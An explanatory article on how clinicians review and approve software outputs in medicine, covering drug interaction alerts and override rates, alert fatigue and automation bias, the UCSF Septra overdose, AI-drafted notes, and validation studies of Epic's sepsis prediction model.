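# Clinician sign-off on algorithmic alerts, triage and AI-drafted documentation

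## What clinicians are asked to approve, and how approval can fail

In clinician sign-off, a doctor, nurse or other health professional accepts an algorithm's output or a drafted document as their own and takes responsibility for it. Hospitals and clinics rely on it wherever software advises on care, such as when a prescribing system warns about a dose, a program scores patients by risk, a triage tool proposes how urgent a case is, or a language model writes up a consultation. Toro-Tobon (2026) notes in *Clinician in the loop* that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they take effect.

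On an ordinary shift, each approval takes a few seconds. A doctor in an emergency department orders levofloxacin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear, and an alert warns that the dose may be too high for the patient's kidney function. The doctor has seen the morning's blood results, thinks the dose is fine and goes ahead. On a medical ward, a nurse sees a new software score that puts the man in bed 12 at high risk of getting worse overnight, and has to decide whether to check on him now or finish the drug round first. In a clinic, a physician ends a consultation and finds the note already written. It reads well, so the physician skims it, changes a phrase and signs.

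### Four kinds of output

Drug alerts mostly come from rules. When a clinician enters an order, the software compares it with a database of doses, allergies, interactions, ages and kidney function, and shows a warning if a rule matches. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that blocks the order until the clinician clicks a button or gives a reason. A passive alert is text beside the order that requires no response. Either way, the clinician changes the order or overrides the alert, which means dismissing it and going ahead with the original order or plan, as the doctor with the levofloxacin did. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, an October 2026 review, states that the word describes only an action. The alert may have been a duplicate, or the clinician may have known of an exception.

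An early-warning score estimates, from vital signs and other data, the risk that a hospital patient will soon get worse. Above some threshold, staff may call the rapid response team, which sees deteriorating ward patients before they have a cardiac arrest or are transferred to intensive care. An acuity score rates how much care a patient needs, and managers often use it to decide how many nurses a shift gets. Neither score comes with an order to approve, so the clinician decides whether to check the patient, repeat the measurements, call a doctor, or judge that the number is wrong and wait. Low scores also affect care, and no clinician signs off on an alert that never fired. *MDEF-AI*, an August 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating a low score or a silent alert as reassurance.

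Triage software recommends which patients should be seen first, or where they should be seen. Many emergency departments sort patients on a five-level scale. On the Korean Triage and Acuity Scale, for example, level 1 is the most critical and level 5 the least. A nurse or doctor confirms or changes the software's recommendation, whether it is a triage level or advice that a caller stay at home. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, as when a heart attack is mistaken for indigestion and the patient waits alongside people with sprained ankles.

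Drafted text is the newest of these outputs. Ambient scribe software records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it, and other tools draft discharge papers or replies to patients' messages. The clinician edits the draft and signs it. A hallucination is a statement in the draft that the conversation or record does not support. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, describes a note from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. An omission is something clinically relevant that was said or recorded but is missing from the draft, such as an allergy the patient mentioned in passing. Omissions may be harder to spot, according to *For the record*, a September 2026 review of ambient scribes, because the reader has to notice what is missing. These tools are already in wide use, and Stanciuc (2026),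 in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counted 27 of them in England's health service.

A clinician who signs a draft adopts it as their own. Guidance from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, quoted by Bala, makes clinicians responsible for the accuracy of a scribe's notes. Some signatures come with an attestation, a written statement that the signer reviewed a document or took part in the care it records. The attestation is often one stock sentence, such as "I have reviewed the above and agree", which is the same whether or not the signer read the note.

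### How often the software is right

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test or alert flags, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, 20 of whom have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert flags 16 of those 20 and 144 patients without sepsis. Its sensitivity is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its positive predictive value is 16 out of 160, or 10%, so a nurse who checks every flagged patient finds no sepsis in nine out of ten.

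Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If the same alert is used where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and its error rates stay the same, it flags 160 true cases and about 118 false ones. This raises its positive predictive value to about 58%, so a nurse there has much better reason to hurry. This is one reason it is hard to say in general how often clinicians should heed an alert.

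### Rejecting nearly everything, accepting nearly everything

Alert fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses to alerts after exposure to many that do not matter. For example, a doctor who has dismissed forty harmless interaction warnings this week might dismiss the forty-first without reading it, even though it concerns a dangerous pair of drugs. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, describes this as a habit in which false alerts make overriding automatic, so clinicians miss the true ones. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes an older, slightly different definition, in which doctors respond less and less to one type of alert as they keep seeing it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* sets out another model, cognitive overload, in which clinicians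 receive a lot of information and have too little time for it. Removing almost any messages should help if the cause is overload, but if the cause is repetition, the hospital has to fix the alert that keeps repeating.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the first form, a physician might sign a note that lists a drug the patient never took because the rest of the note was right. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for both forms. They had 120 Australian medical students, all in the last two years of their degree, prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each case included one drug the patient should not have had. The students missed this error in 49.1% of cases with no alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. In a third set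 of cases, the software gave no warning about the real error and raised a false alarm about a safe drug. The students missed the error in 77.8% of these cases. They withheld the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without alerts.

The students did worse with bad alerts than with no alerts, even though the researchers had told them that the software was sometimes wrong and had given them access to a drug reference. Practising doctors might do better than students, and real software is rarely wrong in every case. The experiment is still fair evidence that people can fail to double-check even when told to.

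In 1997, human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which includes relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it, as *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recounts. The software's accuracy seems to affect which failure occurs. People learn to ignore a system that is usually wrong, and they may stop checking one that is rarely wrong. A brief from AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare research and quality, calls this lapse in attention vigilance decrement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, adds that fluent and assured text may make automation bias more likely, though the review found no study that had tested this directly.

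Convenience also influences what clinicians approve. Doing nothing overrides a passive drug alert but accepts a drafted note, so a tired clinician who does the least possible work will reject nearly all of the alerts and accept nearly all of the drafts, perhaps for the same patient. Disagreeing with a tool can also create extra work and legal risk. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could mean an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and, if the tool turns out to be right, facing liability for a delayed diagnosis.

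If clinicians reject everything the software produces, the hospital could switch it off without changing patients' care. Review is redundant if they accept everything, because patients would get the same care without it. The counterfactual value of review is how much better outcomes are with the clinician's review than they would have been without it, so it is zero when clinicians accept everything. Rejecting everything can have a high value by this measure if the software is bad enough, because it blocks bad advice, but a clinician could do that without reading any of the advice.

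Neither failure shows in the records, because the log still holds a user name, a time and a click for each alert, and the note still carries a signature. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) excerpts a Lancet Viewpoint in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review of AI in health care offers mostly "symbolic reassurance". They blame constraints on clinicians more than carelessness. According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a reviewer would need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A signature does not show that the reviewer had any of these.

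### What override rates and edit rates leave out

Hospitals can easily count overrides and edits, so they tend to have these numbers. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) show that an override rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the alerts were right. They took 382 passive drug alerts from the emergency department of a large Seoul hospital, choosing among the 20 drugs whose alerts doctors most often overrode. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse then read the patients' records and judged both the alert and the response.

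| Panel's verdict on the doctor's response | Alert was right (28) | Alert was wrong (354) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 13 heeded | 340 overridden |
| Inappropriate | 15 overridden | 8 heeded |
| Impossible to judge | 0 | 6 |

Doctors overrode 92.9% of these 382 alerts, and the panel found 92.4% of their responses appropriate. Both figures are high mostly because 354 of the alerts were wrong. Doctors overrode 15 of the 28 that were right. Someone who dismissed every alert unread would have been correct 92.7% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors were. The sample leans towards bad alerts by design, so none of these percentages describes the hospital's system as a whole.

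Even the count of overrides was unreliable. The computer log classed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but Park and colleagues checked the records and found that doctors had often deleted the order and re-entered the same prescription within 48 hours. Their totals imply that this happened in at least 155 of the 182 cases.

A low override rate is also poor evidence of careful review. When Lyell and colleagues gave students false alarms, the students followed nearly two-thirds of them. An auditor who saw only the log would have mistaken them for attentive prescribers.

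Edits to drafted text are ambiguous in the same way. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 encounters in which clinicians had used an ambient scribe made by Abridge, which employs several of the researchers. They estimate that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician added information the software never had, such as an unrecorded conversation or an undocumented observation. Other edits shortened the text, made it more or less certain, or rearranged it into the clinician's preferred format. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors revised AI-written answers to patients' questions. Of their 84 corrections, 27 dealt with wrong or ambiguous content and 63 deleted redundant detail (some did both).

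Personal style accounts for some of the editing of AI-drafted notes. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) tracked how clinicians replaced lay wording in drafts and found that 28 of them, 13.5% of the group, made changes about eight times as large as those of the typical editor. Their drafts are unlikely to have contained eight times as many errors. Light editing is equally hard to interpret. Bala reports that in the Davis pilot, 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors and clinicians signed nearly 15% without edits, but these figures don't show whether the unedited notes were the ones free of serious errors.

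A hospital would instead want to know the catch rate, the share of errors in the output that the reviewer removes before it takes effect. If a batch of drafts contains 50 errors and the clinician removes 30, the catch rate is 60%, regardless of any other edits the clinician made. The difficulty is knowing how many errors there were in total. One solution is the planted error, a mistake put into AI output on purpose to see whether the reviewer notices it.

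Alert fatigue has the same measurement problem, and researchers have mostly not addressed it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined how 22 systematic reviews define the condition in practice, meaning the criteria a study could use to decide whether it is present. Only one review had such a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

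Ray and colleagues illustrate the practical consequences of the gap with a study of medication alerts. Override rates differed by type of alert, and drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides, though not the highest rate of overrides overall. Fatigue ought to produce similar rates across types, because a fatigued doctor dismisses whatever appears. The uneven rates suggest instead that doctors were reading the alerts and underestimating the interaction warnings. If so, cutting the number of these warnings might do little good and could remove some that mattered, while stating the severity of the interaction more clearly might help.

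They propose to measure alert fatigue as a statistically significant and lasting drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as seasonal workload. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. The measure also requires someone to judge what an appropriate response to each alert would have been, which is difficult. When the three clinicians on the Seoul panel independently graded doctors' responses, their agreement was 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

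## Drug alerts at the point of prescribing

Much of the research on overrides concerns drug interaction alerts, which appear when a clinician orders a drug that may react badly with another the patient takes. For example, a doctor might order the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra) for a urinary infection in a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and make him bleed.

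### How an interaction alert fires

When a doctor orders a drug, the software pairs it with each of the patient's other active medicines and looks up each pair in a knowledge base, a database of known interactions that most hospitals buy from a company. Each listed pair has a severity tier, which might range from "contraindicated" down to "precaution". The hospital decides which tiers interrupt the doctor, which appear as text beside the order and which stay hidden. It can make the most dangerous pairs hard stops, which the doctor cannot dismiss. Any other interruptive alert lets the doctor cancel the order or override the warning, sometimes after picking a reason from a menu. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

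Most alert systems use much less information than the doctor has. Malone, Gephart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Meaningful Drug Interaction Alerts* that off-the-shelf software generally issues an alert whenever two interacting drugs are on the patient's list. It often doesn't account for the dose, the route, the timing or the patient's test results, so a cream that barely enters the blood can set off the same warning as a tablet. A doctor switching a patient from one anticoagulant to another may get a warning about giving both, because the software still counts the old one as active. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction* (2024) attributes some false alarms to fixed, broad time windows for deciding that two prescriptions overlap.

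Vendors have little reason to trim the list. Malone and colleagues say that the evidence for most interactions consists of case reports and pharmacological theory, which makes it hard to specify a safe dose or blood result, and that companies fear liability if they remove a warning. Government policy spread these products quickly. A 2009 US law paid hospitals to adopt certified electronic records, and one later condition was that they keep interaction and allergy checks switched on. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* reports that the share of hospitals with such records rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014. It also reports that the alerts in these records are less tailored to local needs than those in the home-grown systems of the 1990s. In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced the system it had spent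 years tuning with a commercial one, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold.

Serious harm from interactions is also rare, so even a correct warning is usually about harm that will not happen. Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, had pharmacists read more than 2,000 patient charts from five Australian hospitals. The pharmacists found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 harmed the patient. If each one had triggered an alert, about one alert in 186 would have preceded harm.

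The number of alerts varies widely between hospitals. Software in the Seoul emergency department that Park and colleagues studied raised about 10 alerts per 100 drug orders. At two Saudi hospitals, the figure for inpatients was 323 per 100, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The Saudi inpatients may have been on more drugs, but much of the thirtyfold gap probably comes from how each hospital set up its software.

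### How often prescribers override

O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. In an earlier count of 34 studies from Asia, Europe and the United States, they ranged from 55% to 98%. Because the rates vary so much, the pooled figure is a poor guide to any one hospital.

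Reported override rates vary partly because the alerts differ and partly because researchers count overrides differently. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three English cardiology wards overriding 69% of 199 alerts of all kinds. In a year of records from a Saudi hospital, doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a rate of 60% in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where many unimportant warnings had been screened out beforehand. Relying on computer logs can also lower the measured rate. Park and colleagues reported 61.9% from logs alone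 at their hospital and later 92.9% from reading charts, though for a different sample of alerts.

### The overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease went into the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) children's hospital for a routine colonoscopy. The correct dose of Septra, one of his regular medicines, was one tablet (UCSF, 2015), but he swallowed about 38. Robert Wachter, a senior physician there, reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

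In *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* (The Doctor Weighs In), the physician Patricia Salber retells how a pharmacist asked a doctor to correct an order for a boy who weighed about 38.5 kilograms. The doctor typed 160, meaning 160 milligrams, but the dose field was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight and produced an order for 38½ tablets. It also displayed an overdose alert, which the doctor dismissed.

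The order then went to the pharmacist. At UCSF, no order went directly from the doctor who signed it to a nurse, and a paediatric pharmacist had to approve every drug for children, according to *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*. This pharmacist was expecting an order for the drug because he had requested the correction. He also saw an alert and went past it.

A robot filled the order. The hospital had installed it in 2010, for $7 million, to pick pills from the shelves and seal them in barcoded packets. A pharmacist or technician counting out 38 tablets by hand would almost certainly have stopped, as noted on the blog Rough Type.

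The nurse was the last check. Salber notes that she usually worked elsewhere and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. The dose seemed large to her. According to GBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016), she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but instead scanned the barcode on the first packet, and the scan confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the tablets, which half filled a cup. His mother had already told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

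The barcode scan could only confirm that the packet matched the order, and the order was wrong. The nurse had questioned the dose but took the match as confirmation that it was right. Only the two alerts checked whether the dose was safe, and both worked as designed. Wachter told WHYY in *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine* that physicians receive 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, presumably across a whole hospital, and that people stop paying attention.

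KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* describes a similar failure at another children's hospital. Doctors missed a relevant warning because it appeared among many trivial ones, and the patient had a potentially lethal reaction, which staff caught in time.

### Were the overrides wrong?

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* covers studies of whether overrides were appropriate. In most of them, pharmacists or physicians checked the overrides against written criteria. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% overall and from 0% to 95% for interaction alerts alone. At one large teaching hospital, reviewers judged 98% of duplicate-drug overrides and 96.5% of allergy overrides appropriate, but only 62% of interaction overrides.

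The most detailed of these studies followed patients in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's from July 2016 to April 2017. Staff overrode 88.5% of about 24,000 alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 selected overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' judgments, then looked for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medicine. The table shows the results by type of alert, with adverse drug events per 100 overrides in the last two columns.

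| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Events after appropriate overrides | Events after inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 0 | 30.8 |
| Old age | 2.3% | 14.3% | 0 | 11.1 |

Overall, events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. The pharmacists' judgments therefore probably reflected real differences in risk, but the rates don't show that heeding the alerts would have prevented the harm. The criteria considered the patient's condition, such as an abnormal heart tracing before the drug was given, so the "inappropriate" group probably included patients who were already at higher risk. In 52 of the 56 events, the reviewers could say only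 that the drug might have been responsible.

The alerts for old age are the exception in the table. Staff accepted nearly all of them, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, they were the most specific to the patient. Clinicians in the same units, with the same workload, could therefore respond to a warning. Most of the few overrides were wrong, as one would expect when the alerts are usually right.

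Prescribers don't always pick out the warnings that matter. At an academic health centre in the year to March 2017, they overrode 95.8% of ordinary high-priority interaction alerts and 87.3% of those in the most severe tier. Reviewers found that 68.7% of the sampled overrides of ordinary alerts were appropriate, compared with one of the 193 overrides in the severe tier.

Whether an override was appropriate also depends on what happens afterwards. In the studies that the 2020 review describes, "will monitor as recommended" could count as a good reason for an override, which is fair if somebody does monitor the patient. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that prescribers used some reasons to pass the matter to another person, though other users often cannot see the reason. A doctor might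 override the warfarin warning because the clinic will check the man's clotting, but not tell anyone at the clinic.

### Whether alerts help patients

Even if most overrides are sound, alerts may be worth having for the few that change an order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that alerts improved prescribing in 58. Alerts that use laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies and dose checks in 6 of 7, but interaction alerts in only 5 of 10. Seven of the 11 studies that measured patient outcomes found a benefit, such as fewer falls.

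Weak study designs probably inflate these totals. Only 13 of the 69 studies were randomised trials, and 8 of those found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the other 56. Most of the others compared prescribing before and after a hospital switched its alerts on, and only 12 allowed for seasonal changes. In a before-and-after study, improvements that would have happened anyway can look like effects of the alerts.

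Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, included only randomised trials and prospective studies with a control group. They found eight, covering 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts roughly doubled the odds that a clinician would change a prescription, though the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.01 to 4.27, only just excludes no effect. The odds of an adverse event from the targeted interactions were 14% lower with alerts, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Mortality was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

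The most direct test comes from the five Australian hospitals. Two introduced electronic records with interaction alerts and three introduced them without, and Baysari and colleagues compared the six months before with the six months after. Alerts made no significant difference to clinically relevant interactions or to harm. So few interactions caused harm that the study could have missed a modest reduction in harm. It is less likely to have missed a similar reduction in relevant interactions, because 48% of patients had at least one.

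AHRQ's review of medication alerts in general is more favourable. It found moderate evidence that alerts reduce errors and low-strength evidence that they reduce adverse drug events. It could not estimate the net benefit, because researchers had mostly measured benefits and harms in different studies.

On balance, the evidence indicates that alerts change some prescriptions, that checks on dose and laboratory results do better than interaction warnings, and that interaction warnings in their usual form have no proven benefit for patients. Hospitals still keep them on. In Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?*, Baysari said she had "a lot of trouble" finding hospitals willing to leave them off because everyone assumed they provided a safety net. She also objects that alerts put responsibility on clinicians, who must work out whether each new warning matters and are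 on record as having dismissed it if something goes wrong.

### Fewer alerts, better alerts and hard stops

One remedy is to tier alerts so that only the worst drug combinations interrupt doctors. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership, describes a randomised trial in nine intensive care units that *The Lancet* published in January 2024. Limiting warnings to high-risk combinations reduced how often patients received them by 12%. Removing low-value warnings can therefore make the remaining ones work better, though patients still received many high-risk combinations. Staff in intensive care watch patients closely, so the effect may differ elsewhere.

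A more ambitious approach is to add the patient's details to the rule. Malone and colleagues wrote rules for eight drug interactions that took account of factors such as dose and test results, and calculated that these would remove 52.4% of the alerts they tested. That figure doesn't measure how prescribers respond to the remaining alerts. *Negligible impact of highly patient-specific decision support for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions* (Beeler, Eschmann and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which precise alerts made little difference. Perhaps doctors were already handling the potassium problem, leaving little for better alerts to improve.

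Hospitals can also send alerts to pharmacists, who know the drugs better and may have more time. But UCSF already required a pharmacist to approve each children's order, and the overdose still went through. Pharmacists also get too many warnings, and those who approve orders all day can easily form the habit of clicking past them. Sending alerts to pharmacists is more likely to help if the hospital first cuts the number of alerts.

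A hard stop prevents reflexive overrides, and it would have blocked the order for 38½ tablets. But it can do harm when the doctor has good reason to go ahead. Researchers ran a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop on warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair in the opening example. The alert changed prescribing, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late and others came off warfarin by mistake. The researchers ended the trial early. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* classes these consequences as not detrimental, but an untreated infection or a lapse in anticoagulation can be serious. Hard stops make most sense for orders that no patient could need, such as a dose dozens of times the normal one, and drug interactions rarely fall into that category.

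### Colour-coded warnings at Penda Health

Language models can read the whole record of a visit, so they may be able to avoid the crude matching of drug pairs. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on an OpenAI model. It checks the clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment during the visit. Green means it found no problem, and yellow marks advice the clinician can choose to read. Red interrupts the clinician, who must read the message before continuing but can still reject it.

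Robert Korom and colleagues at Penda and OpenAI reported in July 2025 on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used the tool and others did not. The software also ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could count the red warnings those clinicians would have seen. At first, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. After Penda began coaching clinicians to use the tool, the share fell to about 20% in the group that saw the warnings and stayed near 40% in the group that did not.

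A clinician might clear a red warning by rewording the note, so the fall in red warnings does not by itself prove better care. But independent physicians who rated a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. In that group, 3.8% of patients later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

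## Sepsis alerts

A drug alert appears after a clinician has ordered something, but a sepsis alert can appear when nobody has suspected a problem.

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages organs such as the kidneys. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite evidence that mortality rises by 4% with each hour of delay. But the early signs are vague. A patient two days after an operation may have a fever, a fast pulse and some confusion without having sepsis. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, says, "We still miss a lot of patients with sepsis."

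Software can recalculate every patient's risk several times an hour, which no nurse has time to do. When a score crosses the threshold, staff can examine the patient, measure lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen), order a blood culture to look for bacteria, or start antibiotics immediately. If the alert is false, the patient may get unnecessary antibiotics while someone else on the ward waits for care.

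### The Michigan figures, step by step

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model uses a weighted formula to turn data in the record into a score from 0 to 100. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues there published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the scores from 38,455 hospitalisations with what happened to the patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of those. It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 6,128 did not involve sepsis.

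| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is 33% (843 of 2,552). Positive predictive value is 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff who examined every flagged patient once would find one case of sepsis in about every eight.

Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged, so they would already have known about most of these cases. The other 183 had not received antibiotics in time. The model flagged 6,971 patients in all, or 38 for each one whose treatment was late. This ratio is closer to the value the alert could add, but it is still generous, because some of the 183 might have fared no better with an earlier warning.

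The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5.

### Epic's reply, and what counts as sepsis

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients. The company said that a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses, and that each hospital has to tune the model before using it (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but it would still miss every patient the lower one missed, so sensitivity would fall below 33%. The researchers' threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range.

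Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. At five minutes per check, 38 checks would take about three hours of staff time for each such patient. A hospital might reasonably spend that time if the alert led to earlier treatment, but a study of past records cannot establish that it does.

There is no single test for sepsis, and the two sides also defined it differently. Epic trained its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and counted the start as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing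 codes are imprecise and that Epic had built a model to predict sepsis "at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

The choice of definition can greatly change the results. Dutta and colleagues tested a newer version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts, using three standard definitions of sepsis. They found 5,832 cases by Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, 3,881 by the CDC's surveillance definition and 2,366 by the one behind Medicare's quality measure. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model's positive predictive value was 11.4%, 5.9% and 6.8% respectively.

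The original version also performed poorly elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. The alert fired in 7,183 visits, and the patient had sepsis at some point in 2,253 (31%) of them, but that count includes alerts that fired after sepsis had begun. The median warning time was zero minutes, and within a six-hour window, sensitivity was 14.7% and positive predictive value was 7.6%.

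*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, cites a major health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023. It attributes this to workload as well as the model. Staff may still have gone to the bedside in response to alerts they didn't acknowledge.

### Reading the clinician's own suspicion

The first version of the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the order could raise the score at the next update and trigger an alert when the doctor was already treating the patient.

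*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such late scores. It covered 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and recalculated the results with progressively earlier cut-offs. The earliest excluded every score after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or a blood culture.

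| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model performed no better than chance before clinicians had acted. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

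Part of the drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so reliance on orders probably accounts for some but not all of Epic's loss. The study also treats every such order as a sign of suspected sepsis, although doctors order fluids and lactate for other reasons.

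To the extent that the score depends on orders, it is a poor independent check. A doctor who has just ordered a blood culture may take a rising score as confirmation, when the order itself raised it. A patient nobody suspects of having sepsis has no such orders, so the score stays low and may reassure staff about the patient they most need a warning about. An auditor comparing alerts with treatment would see them agree, and might credit the software with cases the doctors had found.

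### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, made of many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and finds that the new version outperformed the old one at all four health systems studied. The paper's first author also led the 2021 Michigan study.

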